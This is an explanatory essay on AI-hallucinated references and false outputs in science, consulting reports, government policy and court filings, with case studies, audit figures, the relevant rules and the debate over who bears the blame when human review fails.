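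Software first looked up each title in two large databases of academic work and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed items that weren't academic references, such as news articles. The software corrected titles it had misread and searched again, which left only 1.54% unmatched. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted any that had a clear match or that several other papers had cited.

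Some real references still fail a search like this because they are obscure or badly formatted. The researchers therefore measured the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess over that baseline as hallucinations. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

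The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Their arXiv data end in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued to the end of the year, and the PubMed Central part comes from a 10% sample. Something other than AI could have raised the rate of unmatched references, but the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of language models. The estimate is probably low, because it leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't support.

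Most of the affected papers had a few false references among many real ones. The false ones are hard to notice by reading, because a list of 44 references (about the average in the audit) looks normal even when one of them is invented.

The arXiv's moderators, helped by software, screen papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that the moderators had rejected and found that their rate of non-existent references had reached 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But the moderators accepted far more papers than they rejected, so 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through. This is weak evidence about how well moderators can spot a false reference, because checking reference lists systematically isn't their job and they probably rejected many of those papers for other faults.

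Journal editors and peer reviewers were the next to check the papers. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references. Between them, the authors, reviewers and editors had left 85.3% of the non-existent references in place. The sample excludes papers that were rejected for false references and never published elsewhere, so this figure doesn't measure everything that peer review catches.

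Looking up citations may become less reliable. Once a paper cites a non-existent work, Google Scholar may list that work as an entry, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are increasing. Someone who searches for the title will then find a listing, so a careful checker has to find the work itself.

### Deloitte's reports in Australia

Consulting firms and governments have made the same kind of mistake in documents that matter much more than a reading list. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the computer systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the report under a contract worth A$440,000.

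Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. He first noticed a book attributed to a colleague but well outside her field. He told the Associated Press that it was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Castanet). The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, which he considered more serious because the department relied on the report to know whether it was obeying the law.

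The department seems to have learned of the problem from the press. When a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. The Department of Finance also raised the accuracy of the footnotes, citing a newspaper article of 22 August. Deloitte (2025) wrote to apologise in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, though the firm didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025).

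These documents don't make clear what checks Deloitte made before delivering the report, or whether anyone at the department looked up a footnote before publishing it. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is right, a reader who finds an invented judgment has good reason to doubt the findings she can't check.

A similar problem arose about a year later with a report on merging universities, for which the government of Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays an article in The Guardian, describes hallucinated references and wrong sums. In one scenario, the report added costs of $514 million and $145 million and gave the total as $399 million instead of $659 million. Deloitte had disclosed using generative AI to gather research, summarise information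 and proofread. Nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong totals, but a spreadsheet formula would have exposed them. The state demanded its money back and suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

### KPMG's rule and South Africa's review

There is at least a public statement of what should have happened at KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm. KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it about eight months later. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed correctly to a real source. Several organisations the report presented as AI users, including the bank UBS and Transport for London, said its claims about them were untrue or misleading.

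The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* quotes a KPMG spokesperson as saying the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero's author suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations or the claims, though this is a guess by a company with an interest in the subject. Someone may have checked badly, but it is hard to see how a person could open 45 sources and accept 40 wrong citations.

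EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* reports that EY withdrew a report on loyalty schemes a month earlier, after GPTZero found footnotes that led to missing or irrelevant web pages. EY is the firm for which researchers drew up the sequence of controls described earlier, so having a good plan somewhere in the organisation is not enough.

South Africa's draft national AI policy is the best documented of these cases because members of parliament questioned the people responsible. The cabinet approved the draft in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that it contained fictitious references. The communications department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies", according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*.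 On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

At least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. The draft had gone through many versions since 2024 and several stages of review. At a parliamentary hearing in May, officials said that two of their colleagues had used ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. The department's director-general thought the false references came from a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but she did not confirm this because the investigation was continuing.

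Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of why the review failed. The department relied on staff to disclose when they had used AI or couldn't verify a source. Nobody did, so the people higher up saw no reason to check. ITWeb quotes Malatsi telling the committee, "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He also admitted that the department had no system for detecting false references if staff failed to disclose AI use. iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* confirms that the department discovered the problem only after the press did.

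This doesn't mean that nobody read the draft. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi said in September that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first version onwards. That may well be true, since a minister can argue at length about what a policy should do without ever looking at its reference list. Apparently, nobody else who read the draft looked at the list either.

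The department suspended two officials, and members of parliament worried that it was making scapegoats of them. Malatsi accepted that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that the home affairs department had also suspended two officials a few days earlier, over false references in a white paper on immigration.

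### Why people skip cheap checks

Cost can't easily explain these failures. Looking up 67 references at five minutes each takes less than six hours. At the insurer's rate of £50 an hour, South Africa's department could have found its six false references for about £280, or £47 each. Instead it lost most of a year, and it now hopes to have a new draft by March 2027. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them.

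Deadlines are a common excuse, and they probably matter to a physician with a full clinic or a reviewer with 50 letters to check. The excuse is less convincing for a policy that had been in preparation since 2024. The public statements about the Deloitte and KPMG reports don't mention time pressure.

Unclear responsibility fits the South African case better. The drafters could assume that reviewers would catch mistakes, the reviewers could assume that the drafters had read their sources, and the cabinet could assume that both had done their checks. The scientific papers have the same problem. Authors, moderators, peer reviewers and editors can all look up a reference, but each can reasonably expect one of the others to have done it. Requiring one named person to open every source and record having done so would make clear whose job it is, though that person could still record checks they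 hadn't done.

The organisation that pays for a check often bears only part of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a wrong letter costs the policyholder £1,900 and the insurer £100. Reviewing the letters that the software passed is worthwhile if an error costs more than £1,846, so the total harm of £2,000 justifies it. But an insurer that counts only its own £100 will review only the flagged letters, where the threshold is £59. Refunds, suspensions and legal liability, including court penalties for false citations, make the organisation bear more of the harm. Deloitte's repayment of one instalment in 2025 was a modest incentive, and the firm had to answer for false references again a year later.

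It is hard to draw conclusions from such cases because errors that checks catch, such as invented references that a consultant deletes before a report goes out, don't make the news. Willy Seyama, founder of a South African start-up developing verification software, told a conference that he had identified 59 prominent hallucination cases worldwide, ITWeb reports. Even if that count is accurate, it is tiny compared with the number of documents that organisations now write with AI.

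But many escaped errors also go unreported. Seyama believes that organisations conceal many cases, and although he has a product to sell, he is probably right that few volunteer the information. Rudge happened to know his colleague's work, and KPMG's report circulated for months before anyone publicly challenged it. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often checks work. They are better evidence that a firm or government with skilled staff, a written rule and several rounds of review can still publish a false reference that a search would have exposed.

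The citation audit largely avoids this problem because it searched for every reference, whether or not anyone had complained. However, it can't count the false references that authors removed before submitting their papers. Organisations could fill that gap by recording what their checks catch, but to show how well the checks work, they would also need to know what the checks missed. If a consultancy's checkers removed 60 false references from last year's drafts, and an outside auditor then looked up every reference in the published reports and found five more, the firm could claim a detection rate of about 92%.

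## Who is responsible when a false output gets through

If an auditor finds five false references in a consultancy's published reports, some people would blame whoever approved the reports. They think a named reviewer takes more care because she has to answer for mistakes, and that anyone harmed needs someone to hold to account. Others think the reviewer is often blamed for a system that nobody could have supervised well, while the managers who bought it and set her workload are not. Members of South Africa's parliament had this worry about the two suspended officials.

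### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applying after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

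*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the chatbot's reply as negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

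On this reasoning, the policyholder who receives a wrong letter doesn't have to check it against the insurer's website. But the tribunal required companies only to take reasonable care, so an insurer that had tested its checks might have a defence. The case is also weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

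Courts have been stricter with lawyers. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, concerns a California immigration firm. The firm banned generative AI and told its brief writers, who were unlicensed law graduates, to check their own citations. Two licensed lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, reviewed the drafts but said they "do not normally vet citations". Sethi filed a brief that cited two non-existent cases, and the government's lawyers didn't point them out.

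The judges said they weren't punishing anyone for using AI. The court's rules don't regulate how a lawyer produces a filing, so he may write it alone, delegate part of it or use a model. But the rules require him to support his arguments with legal authorities, and an invented case isn't one. Sethi therefore broke the rules when he signed and filed the brief, regardless of who or what had invented the cases. He also breached his duties of competence and diligence. The ban on AI didn't help him, since no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

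Both lawyers then made things worse. Sethi called the invented cases typographical errors and replaced them with real ones that had similar names but didn't support his argument. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that AI was involved before conceding that it might have been. The court found that both had breached their duty of candour, fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

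Buying a tool made for lawyers isn't a defence either. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer Steven Howe had his staff produce a first draft with CoCounsel, from the legal publisher Westlaw, then worked on it for six hours. Every case he cited was real, but three quotations were false, and he told the court it had reversed a decision that it had upheld. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from the case.

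Courts also don't accept checks by other software as a substitute for reading. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client, partly because of the lawyer's failure to check. The lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

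Judges sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a fair chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility.

### What the case count can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly number of cases fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin largely credits to better models.

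It isn't clear that the number of faulty filings fell as well. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged, but it omits false citations that nobody noticed. Decisions can also come many months after the filing. The count can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The number rose in Canada, where a separate database recorded 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

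Most of the people in these cases aren't lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database in October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves. The share was 83% in the Canadian data. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives 64% for the UK, though it includes suspected and disputed cases. Courts can fine these people or dismiss their claims, but a rule that relies on the fear of losing a professional licence has no effect on them.

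### What the official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't set a detection rate, and neither article expressly requires anyone to test whether overseers catch faulty outputs.

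These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many everyday uses will remain outside the rules. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not a letter about a burst pipe. It also includes tools that help judges research the law, but not tools for lawyers. Including judges' tools is sensible. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge whose law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a decision and people that didn't exist. An appeals court gave the case to another judge.

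In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide called the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in 2024. NIST uses "confabulation" to mean confidently stated false content, which is broader than the word's meaning in the research described earlier. It suggests checking sources and citations both before release and during use, assessing whether operators are proficient, and tracking the results of people and AI working together. The last suggestion is the closest to a request for evidence that review works, but the guide is voluntary, so an organisation can ignore it without penalty.

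The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) interprets the association's model ethics rules as requiring lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of the tools they use. How much they have to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read all of them if she has already tested it on a sample and found it accurate. The opinion therefore lets evidence about the tool replace some of the review, but it doesn't require evidence about the reviewer.

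| | Does someone have to check? | Must they be competent? | Is there a demand for evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Not expressly |
| NIST profile | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Opinion 512 | Yes, depending on tool and task | Yes | No, though tests of the tool can reduce the review |

### Elish on who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, makes the best-known argument against blaming the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

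Elish observes that control over an automated system is spread among its designers, the managers who install it and the person who operates it. Automation reduces the operator's share and often leaves them to step in when something has already gone wrong. Yet investigators, courts and the press still look for the person closest to the failure, as they would with a simpler machine, so the operator gets more blame than their control over the events justifies. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators got much of the blame even though an indicator light had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

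The argument fits the insurer's reviewer quite well. She reads 50 letters a day, didn't choose the software and can't stop colleagues filing old policy schedules. If she approves a letter with the wrong excess, her signature is the easiest thing for an investigator to find.

England's Crown Prosecution Service gave a similar explanation when false authorities, possibly from generative AI, got into its submissions to a court. According to Law Gazette, the service said "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify". It called the mistake an isolated incident and said an internal review had found a low risk of recurrence. That may be right, but blaming one person's failure to check doesn't explain why no one else at the service caught the error before the submissions went to court.

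Defenders of the signature rule can reply that a lawyer has more control over a brief than an operator has over a nuclear reactor in an emergency. He can look up every case he cites before he files, without an alarm sounding. The Ninth Circuit also assumed that Sethi managed his firm. If he did, he was responsible for the process as well as the signature, and the court didn't punish the graduates who wrote the briefs. Elish's premise of limited control therefore doesn't hold in his case.

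They can also say that blaming a reviewer doesn't have to excuse her managers. Elish could accept this, since she doesn't claim that operators are always innocent, but she would ask whether the managers actually get their share of the blame. Her case studies show how blame can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Green on rules that rely on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, applies a related criticism to legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, and his argument goes roughly like this:

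1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore don't give the protection they promise.
4. They still make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and they move responsibility from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.
5. An agency should therefore have to show, before it uses a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that case.

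Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is open to challenge. Much of his evidence comes from tools that predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't look up in a file the way a claims handler can look up the excess. The experiments with AI drafts described earlier do support his claim, though none of them tested a proper review.

A rule requiring oversight can still do good when the oversight is imperfect. A reviewer who catches 60% of faulty letters protects 120 customers a month. Green would answer that the insurer may have started using the tool only because the rule made it seem safe, in which case the reviewed letters should be compared with letters that staff write themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how often oversight rules lead organisations to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected.

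His remedy has drawbacks too. A small council can't run a trial for every tool, and a private insurer doesn't normally hold public votes on its software. A regulator could ask for evidence only where an error would do serious harm, and let similar organisations share the results.

### Where to put the duty

Duties placed on the organisation apply to the people who can change the software, the files and the workload. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the argument that companies would have a reason to replace staff with AI if they could escape liability by blaming faulty AI. Blanchard and colleagues likewise interpret the court cases as basing responsibility on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, rather than on whether they warned people about errors.

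Liability works only if customers notice their losses and claim. In the earlier example, the insurer bore only £100 of the £2,000 harm from a wrong letter. If one customer in ten recovers her £1,900 loss, an error costs the insurer £290 on average. Reading the letters that the software passed is worth paying for only once an average error costs the insurer £1,846, and about 92% of customers would have to recover their losses for that to happen. Moffatt spent months in correspondence and then went to a tribunal over C$880, and most people probably wouldn't do that.

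A regulator or auditor can check how many planted errors the insurer's reviewers catch, without waiting for customers to complain. The result also helps to divide the blame between reviewers and their managers. If reviewers who follow the procedure catch 60% of planted errors, missing a real one is a normal result of the job as their managers designed it. A reviewer who approved the letter without opening the file is more clearly at fault.

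Vendors can fix an error for all their customers at once, which is a good reason to make them liable for some failures. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But a vendor has little control over which policy schedule the insurer puts in a file. It makes more sense to hold vendors to their own claims. Blanchard and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

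Disclosure takes little effort, but general warnings to customers have worked poorly, as described earlier. It may be more useful between colleagues, as the South African case suggests. Some courts also want a promise of verification. According to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law-firm blog post, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must for two years state under oath in each filing whether AI was used and that the signing lawyer verified every citation and quotation. The Fifth Circuit, another US appeals court, considered but declined to adopt an AI certification rule for all lawyers, Vaquill AI reports. A lawyer who hasn't checked can still sign such a statement, though signing a false one exposes him to a heavier penalty.

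### Testing whether a rule works

Charlotin's count isn't enough to tell whether a court's certification rule worked. After the court adopts the rule, the count could fall because models are improving, or rise because the judge may look harder for violations. Researchers would need to search the filings themselves, as the audit of scientific references did, including filings that nobody challenged.

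Many US trial courts assign cases to judges at random, and only some judges require lawyers to certify their use of AI. Researchers could look up every citation in filings before judges with and without this requirement, and compare the error rates before and after each requirement began. Software could do most of the searching. If 1% of filings contained a non-existent case without the rule, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,700 filings from each group.

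Lawyers would also have to read a smaller sample in full, because a rule could reduce invented cases without reducing false descriptions of real ones. The Ninth Circuit thinks false descriptions may be more dangerous in the long run, since attorneys and judges are less likely to notice them. The researchers should record how much time the rule adds and whether it leads people who represent themselves to file fewer sound claims.
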